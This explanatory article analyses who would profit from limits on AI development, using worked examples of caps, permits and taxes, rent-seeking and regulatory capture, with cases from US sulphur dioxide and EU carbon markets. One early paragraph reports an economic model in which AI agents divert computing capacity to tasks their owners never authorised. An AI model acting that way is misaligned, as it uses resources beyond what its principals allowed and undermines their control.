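# Who profits from limits on AI: scarcity rents, incumbent advantage and regulatory capture

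## What is a scarcity rent, and how does a limit on AI create one?

A scarcity rent is the income that a right earns only because a rule keeps the number of such rights below demand. A taxi licence in a city that issues few of them earns its owner such a rent, and so does a share of a national fishing quota. If a government held the development of artificial intelligence (AI) below the level that companies would choose, permission to develop AI would become valuable in the same way. That value might go to the leading AI companies, their suppliers, the state or the public, depending on how the government wrote the rule. Whether an AI company loses or profits from a limit therefore depends on more than how tight the limit is.

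### Why anyone would limit AI

The economic case for a limit rests on costs that developers do not bear. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and factory smoke is the standard example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, describes many AI harms as falling on third parties, so the cost of developing a product does not include its full cost to society. Competition also discourages restraint, because a company that delays a model for further testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

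A company whose smoke harms its neighbours can expect to pay damages, but after human extinction there would be no court to award them. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, said that developers stand to gain trillions of dollars from AI that could automate the whole economy, but would face no liability if it led to extinction instead.

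Developers would share in an AI disaster, but that may not be enough to make them careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the loss from a catastrophe falls equally on every competitor, and finds that a higher risk of catastrophe still does not stop the race. Part of the reason is that a developer weighs its own share of the loss and ignores everyone else's, and if it expects a rival to press ahead anyway, holding back makes it little safer.

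*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In its model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to tasks their owners never authorised. More diversion across the economy makes a shared loss more likely, but each investor in AI capacity treats the probability of that loss as given. Under the model's conditions, a small coordinated cut in capacity therefore leaves people better off. Other conditions can reverse this result. In an example with two industries, extra capacity in one makes the other's product scarcer and more expensive, which draws that industry's agents back to useful work and reduces total diversion. The externality is thus a reason to consider a limit, but it does not prove that any particular limit helps, and the question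 of who would profit arises in either case.

### Caps, permits, licences and taxes

A quantity limit is any rule that restricts how much of an activity may happen or who may do it. A cap, for instance, sets a maximum total, which the state usually divides into permits. Each permit gives its holder the right to a measured amount of the activity, such as a tonne of emissions or a fixed number of hours on an AI chip. Only some schemes let holders sell their permits. A licence is permission for a named firm to do something, and it usually has no unit of measure and cannot be sold. Economists call it grandfathering when the state gives rights free to existing firms in proportion to their past activity. The state can also auction the rights.

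A tax charges firms for each unit and lets them choose the quantity. The early twentieth-century economist Arthur Pigou proposed setting the tax equal to the harm each unit does to others, so that firms bear the full cost of their activity. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count catastrophic risk among AI's possible harms to others (externalities), and add that a tax can discourage harm, redistribute gains and pay for oversight. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests taxing the electricity that data centres use, carbon emissions, or the number of computing operations each company performs. Permits could instead limit any of these. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey both taxes on compute (the computation used to train or run AI models) and state-issued permits for it.

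Some regulations don't limit quantity. Fullerton and Metcalf (1998), in *Environmental Taxes and the Double-Dividend Hypothesis*, point to rules that require every firm to use the latest technology or to pollute less per unit of output. Such a rule raises costs, but a firm that complies can produce as much as it likes, so no right becomes scarce. A requirement that every new AI model pass a set of safety tests would work this way, as long as any developer could have its models tested.

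Ellerman (2009) took a broader view in *Written Testimony of A. Denny Ellerman*, telling a US Senate committee that any constraint on emissions creates a scarcity rent and that prescriptive rules only hide it. Ellerman's example was an American air-quality standard that was stricter for new facilities than for old ones, which raised the value of the old ones. These views are mostly compatible if the rent depends on whether the rule shuts somebody out. A safety test that exempted existing models would give their owners a rent, while the same test applied to everyone would create little or none.

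### A worked example

Suppose demand for AI services is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price per unit and Q is the number of units customers buy in a year at that price. Each unit costs 20 to supply, including a normal return on the supplier's capital. Without a limit, any company that charges more than 20 loses its customers to a rival, so the price settles at 20. Customers buy 80 units, and no supplier makes a profit beyond the normal return.

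Now the state caps sales at 50 units. Customers would still buy 80 at the old price, so the price rises to 50, where they want only 50 units. Each unit still costs 20 to supply, so the price exceeds the cost by 30 on each of the 50 units, for a total scarcity rent of 1,500.

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most customers would have paid and what they do pay. On a straight demand line, it is the area of a triangle, which the cap shrinks from 3,200 (½ × 80 × 80) to 1,250 (½ × 50 × 50). Customers therefore lose 1,950. Of this, 1,500 goes to whoever collects the rent. The other 450 (½ × 30 × 30) is surplus that nobody receives, because customers no longer buy 30 units for which they would have paid between 20 and 50 each.

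These sums leave out the benefit of lower risk, which is the reason for the cap. A full accounting would weigh that benefit, which the example doesn't estimate, against the 450 of lost trade. The example also caps sales, whereas a limit on frontier AI could well apply to the development of new models, and that difference affects where in the supply chain the rent ends up.

### Three ways to reach the same quantity

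Suppose the state creates 50 permits, one for each unit of AI services, and gives them free to the existing companies. The companies still charge customers 50 a unit, because a permit has a resale value. A company with no permit would pay up to 30 for one, since it could then sell at 50 a service that costs 20 to supply. A company that uses its own permit gives up that 30. Goulder and Schein (2013), in *Carbon Taxes vs. Cap and Trade*, call this an opportunity cost and conclude that free permits give firms the same incentive to cut back as permits they must buy. The companies keep the full 1,500, which is 30 on each of the 50 permits. *Allowance Allocation*, an explainer on climate legislation from the research institute Resources for the Future, calls gains of this kind windfall profits.

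If the state auctions the 50 permits instead, companies bid against one another until a permit costs 30. At 25, the buyer would still make a profit of 5, so another company would bid more. Each unit now costs a company 20 to supply plus 30 for the permit, which equals the 50 that customers pay, and the state collects the 1,500.

A tax of 30 per unit, with no permits, raises the cost of each unit from 20 to 50. Competition holds the price at 50, and at that price customers buy 50 units. The state collects 30 × 50 = 1,500.

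| | Price | Units sold | Loss to customers | Gain to companies | Revenue to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 free permits | 50 | 50 | 1,950 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 50 auctioned permits | 50 | 50 | 1,950 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Tax of 30 | 50 | 50 | 1,950 | 0 | 1,500 |

Customers pay the same price and buy the same amount whichever method the state picks, and only the recipient of the rent differs. The state can also split the rent. If it gave away 25 permits and auctioned 25, the companies and the state would get 750 each. Fullerton and Metcalf (2002), in *Cap and Trade Policies in the Presence of Monopoly and Distortionary Taxation*, note that giving away half the permits amounts to a tax with half its revenue returned in fixed sums.

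A tax can have the same effect as giving permits away for free. Goulder and Schein describe a tax that exempts a set amount of each firm's activity and lets firms trade the exemptions. If the exemptions covered 50 units in total, the tax of 30 per unit would raise no money, and the 1,500 would go to the companies holding the exemptions. Knowing that a policy is a tax or an auction is therefore not enough to tell who benefits. As Ellerman pointed out, the government is only the first recipient of auction revenue. It can spend the money, pay it out to households, or return it to the companies that bought the permits.

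The match between a tax and an auctioned cap depends on two conditions. One is that the state knows the demand for AI services. If demand turned out stronger than expected, at P = 120 − Q, a cap of 50 would push the price to 70 and the rent to 2,500. A tax of 30 would hold the price at 50, sales would rise to 70 units, and the state would collect 2,100. (Which kind of control works better under such uncertainty is a question that Martin Weitzman made famous in 1974.)

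The other condition is competitive bidding. If only a handful of companies could use the permits and they kept their bids to 10, the state would receive 500 and the companies would keep 1,000. MacKenzie cautions in *Prices versus quantities with distributional rent seeking* that interest groups can fight over tax revenue much as companies fight over free permits, so moving the rent into the public budget does not end the fight for it.

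### The comparison with a cartel

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to limit output to keep the price up. Competition law forbids cartels in most countries. If the AI companies in the example formed one, they would choose the quantity that gives the largest total profit, as a monopolist would. Profit is the margin times the quantity, or (P − 20) × Q. The demand line gives P = 100 − Q, so profit equals (80 − Q) × Q. It peaks at Q = 40, where the price is 60 and the profit is 1,600.

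The cap of 50 with free permits legally earns the companies 1,500, or 94% of the cartel's profit. Fullerton and Metcalf make the same observation about pollution. If every unit of output causes a fixed amount of pollution, an order to cut pollution to 90% of last year's level also requires firms to cut output to 90%, which the law would normally bar them from agreeing to do. The price rises while the cost of each unit stays the same.

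In one respect the cap suits the companies better than a cartel would, because the state punishes companies that exceed it. Cartels often break down because each member can gain by quietly selling more than its share.

The 94% follows from the chosen numbers and is not an estimate for the actual AI industry, but the relationship between the cap and the rent applies more generally. A loose cap of 70 units yields a rent of only 700. Tightening it to 60 yields 1,200, and the rent keeps growing until the cap reaches 40, the cartel's own choice. Further tightening reduces the rent. A cap of 30 yields 1,500, the same as a cap of 50, but customers lose 2,750 instead of 1,950. A complete ban yields no rent because nobody has anything left to sell. Companies that expect free permits would therefore welcome a limit up to a point and resist it beyond that, whatever they think about the risks of AI.

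### High prices with other causes

AI companies can charge well above their costs for reasons unrelated to a limit, most obviously market power. If the companies in the example already behaved like a cartel and sold 40 units, a cap of 50 would change nothing, and their profit of 1,600 would all be monopoly profit. A cap of 30 would reduce their profit to 1,500. Fullerton and Metcalf treat permit rents and monopoly profits as separate sources of income in their 2002 model, and find that a limit on pollution reduces the monopoly's profits. So free permits are worth most to companies that would otherwise compete hard with one another.

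Past investment can also make a company look as if it were collecting a rent. A developer pays to train a model before it sells anything, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars. In the example, each unit costs 20, of which perhaps 12 covers running the model and 8 recovers the cost of training it. Nobody would have trained the model without that margin of 8 on each sale, but someone who looked only at running costs might call it excess profit.

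The same caution applies to permits once they are sold. A company that buys a permit for 30 and earns a margin of 30 from it gains nothing, because the rent went to the seller.

A chip shortage is the hardest case to distinguish from a legal limit, because the arithmetic can be identical. If the world had only enough chips to supply 50 units of AI services, the price would rise to 50 without any rule, and whoever controlled the chips could collect 1,500. Many economists would call this a scarcity rent too. Ellerman gives the price of land as the most familiar example, and no cap created that shortage. The narrower meaning is more useful for judging a limit on AI, because it covers only the income that would vanish if the state repealed the rule. If there are only enough chips for 45 units, a cap of 50 does not bind and creates no rent, however high prices may be.

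Physical shortages also tend to ease because high prices encourage manufacturers to build more chip factories, while a cap stays where it is until somebody changes it. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which even a fixed stock of compute may stop earning a rent. In one simulation, better technology could get more out of the same compute, and with demand held fixed the rent fell from 64 to almost nothing. In another, compute set a hard ceiling on output that continued to bind, and the rent rose from 446 to 607.

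A legal cap could resemble either case, depending on what it limits. A cap on AI services sold is a hard ceiling, while a cap on chips is closer to a fixed stock, because better algorithms would let companies do more with the chips they have. Unless demand kept pace, the rent from a chip cap could shrink over time even if the law didn't change.

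## Why might an industry prefer a limit to a tax?

In the worked example, a tax of 30 a unit and 50 free permits reduced sales equally, but the companies kept 1,500 under the permits and nothing under the tax. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock used this kind of difference to explain why governments usually chose direct controls on pollution, even though most economists recommended taxes. In *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975), they argued that polluters prefer the controls and have the political means to get them.

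### A quota on every company

Their argument concerns companies whose cost per unit depends on how much they produce. Suppose 40 identical companies supply the AI services in the example. Each has fixed costs of 20 a year, and producing q units costs it another 5q². Cost per unit is lowest when a company produces 2 units, at a total cost of 40, or 20 per unit. Together the companies sell 80 units at a price of 20, as before, and earn only the normal return.

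A tax of 30 a unit makes each company cut back until the price just covers the tax plus the cost of its last unit. While all 40 companies remain in business, each sells 1.4 units, for a total of 56, at a price of 44. Each company takes in 19.6 a year after tax and has costs of 29.8, so it loses 10.2. It stays open for a time because if it closed, it would lose the whole fixed cost of 20. As equipment wears out and leases end, some companies leave and the price rises. Companies stop leaving when 25 remain, each selling 2 units at a price of 50 and earning the normal return again.

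Now suppose the state instead forbids each company to sell more than 1.25 units and bars new companies. Total sales again fall to 50 and the price rises to 50. Cost per unit rises to 22.25 because each company spreads its fixed cost over fewer units. That still leaves a profit of 27.75 per unit, or about 1,390 a year for the industry. This is less than the earlier rent of 1,500 because the quota keeps 40 companies running below their efficient size, when 25 companies at that size could produce the same amount.

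| | Companies | Units sold | Price | Yearly profit per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Tax of 30, at first | 40 | 56 | 44 | −10.2 |
| Tax of 30, after exits | 25 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Quota of 1.25 each, entry barred | 40 | 50 | 50 | 34.7 |
| Quota of 1.25 each, entry open | about 62 | about 78 | 22.25 | 0 |

The last row shows what happens if newcomers can enter on the same terms. They keep entering until the price falls to the cost of 22.25, at which point the industry sells almost as much as it did before the quota. So a quota on each company protects neither profits nor the public unless entry is also barred.

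Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997), in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, draw two conclusions from Buchanan and Tullock's model. First, companies may prefer a quota to no regulation. Second, even when a quota is strict enough to cause losses, companies still prefer it to a tax, because a tax also charges them for everything they continue to produce.

### Two objections from 1976

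Yohe (1976), in *Polluters profits and political response*, pointed out that the comparison is not quite fair to taxes. The objection concerns the part of the article about producers, where Buchanan and Tullock's quota is not economically equivalent to their tax and the regulated firms keep the difference. Yohe argued that if the quantity control were properly matched to the tax, economists would have no general reason to favour the tax, nor companies to favour the quota. The auctioned permits in the earlier example are a control of this kind. Fullerton (2001), in *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies*, shows more broadly that eight kinds of policy, including taxes, permits and regulations, can have the same effects on efficiency while distributing the gains and losses differently.

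Yohe's criticism narrows the theory without refuting it. Companies want free permits and barriers to new competitors, and would have no special preference for a quantity limit without them. In practice, governments have tended to provide both. Keohane and colleagues note that the United States nearly always gave tradable pollution permits to existing polluters for free, and that its conventional standards were typically far stricter for new plants than for old ones.

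Main and Baird (1976), in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, found an error in a different part of Buchanan and Tullock's article. In the fourth section, Buchanan and Tullock discussed two people who each harm the other through their consumption, rather than an industry. They claimed that one of the two could prefer equal quotas to a tax. Main and Baird showed that both would prefer the tax if the state returned the revenue to them in equal shares.

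An example with two people whose demand is linear shows why. Each buys 10 units at a price of 10. A tax of 4 a unit leads the more flexible person to cut back to 6 units and the other to 8. The tax raises 56 and each gets 28 back, which leaves the flexible person worse off by 4 and the other by 8. An equal quota of 7 units each would reduce total consumption by the same amount but leave them worse off by 4.5 and 9. If they could trade their quotas, the flexible person would sell one unit to the other, and they would consume 6 and 8 units, as under the tax. Main and Baird asked why anyone who preferred equal quotas would pay to move away from them.

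They conceded that the tax loses its appeal if people value what the government buys with the revenue less than the revenue itself, and they suspected that this was the real reason equal quotas were popular. Their correction doesn't affect the argument about industry, because the companies paying the tax expect to get little of it back.

### What share prices showed

The model also assumes, unrealistically, that companies can reduce pollution only by producing less, and not by installing filters or changing their materials. Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, worked out when regulation could still raise profits if companies have these options. Roughly, it has to add more to the cost of a company's last units than to its average cost. The company then cuts output, and the market price can rise by more than the average cost does.

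They tested the idea on the share prices of textile and smelting companies, using a method called an event study. This method estimates how a company's shares normally move with the stock market, then checks whether they did better or worse than that when news of a regulation arrived. Investors who expect the rule to raise future profits should bid the shares up at once, so the unexplained movement (the abnormal return) estimates what the rule is worth to the owners.

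The textile test concerned a limit on cotton dust, which causes lung disease in mill workers. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) brought the limit into effect in 1980. *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (Feroz, Haag and Raab, 1995) describes how Maloney and McCormick examined monthly stock returns for 14 textile companies over twelve months. They found positive abnormal returns for both cotton companies and makers of synthetic fibres. The safety rule appeared to make the regulated companies richer even though it was costly.

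*The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards* (Hughes, Magat and Ricks, 1986) largely failed to support this finding. It used daily returns and 17 separate events in the history of the rule, and no single event moved the shares by a statistically significant amount. Taken together, the events suggested that investors expected the rule to harm the industry or leave it unaffected, and the best estimate was a fall of about 23% in the value of cotton companies. Larger companies did not gain an advantage. This second study deserves more weight than the first, because over a whole year many things besides a dust rule can move the shares of 14 companies.

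Even a better-designed event study can only detect news that surprises investors, and the dust rule had been in public dispute for years before it took effect. McWilliams and Siegel, in *Event Studies in Management Research*, tried to replicate three published event studies and warned that careless design can produce false conclusions about whether an event mattered. A rise in share prices also doesn't show what caused it. Some researchers argued that the dust rule pushed mills into buying modern machinery that paid for itself, which would raise profits without any scarcity rent.

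Feroz and colleagues examined this possibility using company accounts from 1974 to 1991. They compared each year's revenue with the assets, equity and costs used to produce it, and judged the surviving companies more efficient after 1980. Large companies did better than small ones. In the main textile category, the number of small companies in their data fell by 43%, compared with 24% for large ones. But the dust rule may have contributed little to these results. Textile companies had been disappearing since the mid-1970s under pressure from imports, and companies that survive tend to be the more successful ones.

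Keohane and colleagues identify a larger gap in this research. Event studies measure whether a company gained from a regulation, not whether it asked for that regulation. When Keohane and colleagues wrote, hardly anyone had directly tested whether companies lobby hardest for the rules that would pay them most.

### How a small group gets its way

Buchanan and Tullock assumed that industry would get what it wanted. The usual justification is that a few companies with a lot at stake find it easier to organise than millions of people with a little at stake. In American peanut farming, for example, quotas, import restrictions and price supports moved an average of $255 million a year from consumers to producers between 1982 and 1987, according to figures that Keohane and colleagues cite. The programme cost each consumer $1.23 a year and gave each peanut farmer $11,100, so farmers had much more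 reason to defend it than consumers had to fight it. The people who would share the revenue from a tax, like the peanut consumers, each have little at stake.

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, built a general theory on this imbalance. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries commonly seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which many people now call regulatory capture. Stigler thought a well-organised industry would often rather control entry to its market than receive a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it.

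Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) refined the theory. In Peltzman's account, a politician wants support from both producers and consumers, so neither side gets everything it wants. In the example with constant costs, tightening the cap from 50 units to the cartel's preferred 40 would raise the companies' rent by only 100 and cost customers another 450. A politician who needed the customers' votes as well as the companies' money would probably set the cap somewhere above 40.

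Keohane and colleagues describe the Stigler-Peltzman model as an auction in which the highest bidder gets the policy. They explain that the model treats the government as a single actor, so it leaves out differences among legislators and any gap between what a legislature orders and what an agency does.

Firms in the same industry can want different policies. In 1986 US regulators proposed letting airlines own and trade the take-off and landing slots they already used at four crowded airports. The large airlines, which held most of the slots, supported the plan. Smaller airlines that hoped to grow, such as People Express, wanted the government to auction many of the slots or hand them out by lottery. Similarly, owners of large oil refineries, which could remove lead from petrol cheaply, backed tradable permits for lead, while small refineries fiercely opposed them. Not all the evidence fits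 this pattern. A study of votes on US water pollution law found that legislators with a paper producer in their district opposed the law whether or not that producer stood to gain on its competitors.

Few companies would argue for a limit by saying it would make them rich, but they can benefit from allies who support it on moral grounds. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in US regulatory agencies, coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for this kind of coalition. Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The two groups don't need to meet, because the Baptists' public support is enough to give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban.

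*Taxation, Political Action, and Superfund* (Yandle, 1989) applied the idea to pollution. Environmentalists objected to taxes as a licence to pollute, and industry didn't want to pay them, but both could support rules that required particular equipment. Yandle argued that such rules turn existing companies into a cartel by limiting entry and coordinating output. He acknowledged support from several business groups, including the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' lobby, which had its own reasons to oppose taxes on harmful products.

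The group with the moral motive in such a coalition can change its mind about how to pursue its goal. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, championed tradable permits for sulphur dioxide in 1990, when most other environmental groups were hostile to markets in pollution. The theory also has no bearing on whether the moral case is sound, since drinking on Sundays may do harm even if bootleggers profit from the ban.

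### The cost of competing for the rent

Companies that expect a limit to create a rent will spend money to secure it. Economists call this rent-seeking, which means unproductive effort to obtain a rent. Tullock described the problem in 1967, using tariffs, monopolies and theft as examples. In the case of theft, burglars spend money on tools and their victims spend money on locks, but neither expense adds to total wealth. Anne Krueger named the problem in a 1974 article on import licences.

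A simple contest shows how large the cost can be. Suppose n equally placed companies compete for a rent worth V, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent on lobbying. MacKenzie uses this rule to model both tax revenue and free permits, and notes that one can also read the chance of winning as a share of the rent. If a company spends x and its rivals together spend Y, its expected gain is

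V × x/(x + Y) − x.

The company raises its spending until one more unit of money adds exactly one unit to the prize it can expect, which happens when

V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

Equal companies spend equal amounts, so Y is (n − 1)x. Substituting this into the condition shows that each company spends V(n − 1)/n² and that together they spend V(n − 1)/n.

Four companies competing for the rent of 1,500 would therefore spend about 281 each, or 1,125 in total, leaving them 375 of the rent between them. Total spending would be 750 with two companies and 1,350 with ten. Each company acts sensibly given what the others do, but all four would be better off if they agreed to halve their spending.

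If the 1,125 pays for the work of lawyers and lobbyists who could have done something useful, society loses it on top of the 450 in lost trade from the cap. But a campaign donation moves money to a politician without using up much work, so the total spent is an upper limit on the waste.

Unequal rivals usually waste less. Suppose only two companies compete, and one has such good connections that each unit of money it spends counts three times as much as its rival's. The weaker company has little reason to spend heavily, so the stronger one can spend less too. Each spends about 281, for a total of 562 instead of the 750 that two equally connected companies would spend, and the stronger company wins three times out of four.

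Spending on lobbying can fall to nothing if a fixed rule decides who gets the rights and lobbying cannot change it, but such rules are hard to write. The US acid rain law of 1990 contained what MacKenzie calls a ratchet, which scaled down everyone's allocation if lobbying won extra permits for some. This kept total emissions on target but left the shares open to lobbying, and the politics of the law became a fight over them. Keohane and colleagues point out that if companies expect a rule based on past activity, they might pollute more now to qualify for more permits later.

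More groups usually lobby over tax revenue than over free permits, because anyone can seek a share of the money, and more groups means more spending on lobbying. MacKenzie adds that there may be less to win, because collecting the tax uses up some of the revenue and the law may earmark part of it in advance. Which policy wastes more depends on how many groups lobby and how much they stand to gain.

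### When a limit pays

Companies usually prefer a limit to an equally strict tax if they receive the rights for free. If the state auctions the rights competitively, they gain nothing from the limit. For companies to prefer a limit to no rule at all, newcomers must also be unable to add to total sales, or the rent disappears, as in the last row of the table. A tradable cap meets this condition without banning new companies, because a newcomer has to buy permits from an existing holder. The original owners therefore collect the rent even if they leave the business.

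Demand must also be inelastic, meaning that customers buy only a little less when the price rises. Suppose the 40 companies again start with 80 units at a price of 20, but demand is now P = 40 − Q/4, so a small price rise drives many customers away. The same quota of 1.25 units each raises the price only to 27.50. The industry's profit is about 260, compared with about 1,390 in the earlier example, and lobbying for the quota might cost more than it brings in.

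A close substitute outside the limit has a similar effect. Suppose demand is as it was originally and a foreign supplier offers an equally good service at 30 in any quantity. The 40 companies can charge no more than 30, and their profit falls to about 390. Customers buy 20 units from the foreign supplier, so total use falls to 70 units rather than 50. If the foreign price were 22, the companies would make a loss under the quota.

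A substitute does not hurt the regulated companies in this way when they expect to own it. DuPont and Imperial Chemical Industries were the largest producers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. Keohane and colleagues report that both companies supported a ban on CFCs, in large part because they were best placed to develop the replacements.

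## Who captured the rents when emissions were capped?

DuPont and other makers of ozone-damaging chemicals received free production rights under an American cap in 1988, but Congress taxed away part of the rent. US power companies received free permits to emit sulphur dioxide under a 1990 law, and much of the permits' value probably reached electricity customers. European power companies received free permits to emit carbon dioxide from 2005 and kept most of the value for years.

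### Sulphur dioxide in the United States

Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants is the main cause of acid rain. In 1990 Congress capped these emissions at roughly 9 million tons a year from 2000. It created permits, called allowances, that each let the holder emit one ton. Holders could use, sell or save them for later years. The first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered only the 261 dirtiest generating units, and the second covered almost every power plant that burned fossil fuel.

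In *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, Joskow and Schmalensee (1998) put the expected value of the allowances at about $5 billion a year, or roughly $560 each. Schmalensee had helped the government prepare its proposal for the programme, and Joskow sat on the committee that advised on the detailed rules.

Congress gave practically all the value of the allowances to companies that already ran power plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held back 2.8% of the allowances for a yearly auction, but it returned the proceeds to those companies. The auctions were meant to reassure newer power producers, who feared that established companies would refuse to sell them allowances at any price.

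In the first phase, the basic formula multiplied each unit's fuel use in 1985–87 by a standard rate of 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat in the fuel. Two plants that had burned the same amount of fuel would get the same number of allowances, even if one was much dirtier. Midwestern lawmakers then won an extra 200,000 allowances a year for Illinois, Indiana and Ohio. Those three states received 93% of all states' gains relative to the formula. Two generating units in Wisconsin that had shut in 1988 also received allowances, which their owners could sell.

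The states that received more allowances than the formula gave them gained only about 141,000 a year between them, or 2.5% of the first-phase total. These were worth $28 million a year at $200 each, the price that Joskow and Schmalensee use for this phase. States that mined high-sulphur coal gained more from another provision. Congress set aside 3.5 million allowances over five years for plants that installed scrubbers. Scrubbers remove sulphur from smoke, so these plants could keep burning local coal.

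The rules for the second phase contained about 30 provisions. One applied to states with more than 25% population growth between 1980 and 1988 and more than 30 million kilowatts of generating capacity, and only Florida qualified. Another favoured companies that supplied electricity, steam and natural gas to a city and one neighbouring county, a description that fit Consolidated Edison of New York.

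The coal states did badly in the second phase, even though they had the most to lose from the law and had blocked earlier versions for most of the 1980s. A simple theory of lobbying would predict that they did best. Joskow and Schmalensee compared the final law with a simple rule that multiplied each plant's past fuel use by 1.2 pounds or its actual emission rate, whichever was lower, and scaled the results to fit the cap.

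| Type of generating unit | Past emissions (million tons a year) | Allowances under the simple rule (million a year) | Allowances under the final law (million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty (1.2 pounds or more) | 13.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Moderate (0.6 to 1.2 pounds) | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Clean (under 0.6 pounds) | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.86 |

The clean plants received more than twice as many allowances as they needed for their past emissions. West Virginia, a coal state, got 18% less than it would have averaged under three alternative rules, while California got about three times as much.

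Joskow and Schmalensee think that majority politics explains the allocation better than capture by a narrow interest. Many fairly clean states each stood to gain a little, and they outnumbered the few dirty ones. Neither house voted on the allocation separately, but in Joskow and Schmalensee's simulations of such votes, the actual allocation beat the plausible alternatives. Swing states in the 1988 presidential election also did well. Even so, one measure of a state's dirtiness and one of its political weight together explained only 18% to 40% of the differences between states. Lobbying clearly affected the details, but no simple theory predicts who won.

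The ratchet that MacKenzie described kept the total fixed as these provisions accumulated. It cut second-phase allocations by 9.6%, though most of those involved had expected less than 5%.

Power companies also did not necessarily keep the value of the allowances they received. Most US power companies in the 1990s were local monopolies, and state regulators set their prices according to their costs. A free allowance generally added nothing to the price, and regulators could require a company that sold spare allowances to share the gain with its customers. Congress seems to have understood this. It left three plants out of the Midwestern bonus because they sold power to federal uranium facilities at cost plus a margin, so the benefit would presumably have gone to the buyer.

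The rent was also smaller than expected, because cutting emissions turned out to be cheap. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) attributes a substantial part of the savings to the earlier deregulation of American railways, which had made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from the West. Allowances sold for less than $200 during most of the 1990s.

### Why European power companies charged for free permits

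The European Union (EU) started its carbon market for power stations and heavy industry in 2005. In the first phase, which ran until 2007, companies received almost all the permits they needed for free, as Sijm, Hers and Wetzelaer explain in *Options to address concerns regarding EU ETS–induced increases in power prices*. But unlike most American power companies, many European ones sold electricity in wholesale markets where no regulator tied the price to their costs.

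In such a market, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand usually sets the price for everyone. Suppose a coal plant spends €30 on fuel to generate a megawatt-hour of electricity and emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while a gas plant spends €45 and emits 0.4 tonnes. A permit to emit one tonne sells for €20.

At night the coal plant alone can meet demand. Before the carbon market, its owner would have run it for any price above €30 per megawatt-hour. Now each megawatt-hour uses up permits that the owner could sell for €18, so running the plant makes sense only if the price is at least €48. The price therefore rises by €18 even if the owner received the permits free and has spent nothing extra.

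By day, demand is high enough that the gas plant must run too. The permits it needs are worth €8 per megawatt-hour, so the price rises from €45 to €53. The coal plant's owner gains again, but only €8 per megawatt-hour. An owner who had to buy all the permits would break even at night and lose €10 per megawatt-hour by day.

A nuclear plant needs no permits and gets none, but it sells at the same higher price, so it gains €18 at night and €8 by day. Auctioning the permits would take away the coal owner's windfall but not the nuclear owner's. A limit can therefore enrich companies that hold no rights under it, provided the limit doesn't apply to them and they sell the same product as the companies it covers.

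The example also shows why estimates of pass-through vary. *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) estimated that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on between 60% and 100% of their carbon costs. The rate depended partly on the emissions of the plant that set the price. The paper concluded that power companies had made substantial windfall profits. But fuel prices were also rising in 2005, so an estimate from the market's first months has to separate the effect of permits from that of fuel.

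Natalia Fabra and Mar Reguant had more data for their 2014 study of the Spanish wholesale market, which covered the years before and after the carbon market began. According to *Pass-Through of Emissions Charges in Electricity Markets*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, a €1 increase in emissions costs raised the electricity price by more than 80 cents on average, and by the full euro at times of peak demand. One likely reason is that a coal plant is expensive to stop and restart, so its owner may keep it running overnight when demand is low, at a price that doesn't fully cover the permits.

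According to UC3M, Fabra's university in Madrid, the carbon market cost the companies nothing, because they had received their permits free, and gave them a windfall worth 80% of their emissions costs. If permits cost €20, a company that emitted a million tonnes would receive the €20 million of permits it needed for free and collect an extra €16 million from customers.

### The price collapse and the move to auctions

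The windfall lasted only as long as permits were scarce. In the first phase, each national government decided how many permits to give its own companies, subject to approval from the European Commission, and most governments were generous. The first official emissions figures, published in spring 2006, showed that companies had received about 4% more permits than they needed in 2005. Within days, the price fell by about half from around €30. Companies could not save first-phase permits for use after 2007, so by the end of that year a permit was worth almost nothing.

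Every company had an interest in asking for more permits, and every government in protecting its own industry. Together they destroyed the rent that made the permits valuable, an outcome the American ratchet had prevented.

The EU set tighter limits for 2008 to 2012 but still gave most permits away. In a 2008 report for the conservation group WWF, the analysis firm Point Carbon projected that power companies in five countries would make windfall profits of €23 billion to €71 billion over those five years. The projection assumed a permit price of €21 to €32. The recession then reduced emissions, and the price was well below that range for most of the period, so the actual windfall was probably near or below the bottom of the estimate.

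Since 2013 most power companies have had to buy the emission permits they need to generate electricity, usually at auction. The main exception is that some lower-income member states can give their power companies free permits in return for investment in modernising the sector. Electricity prices still include the cost of carbon, as they did when the permits were free, but most of the money now goes to governments.

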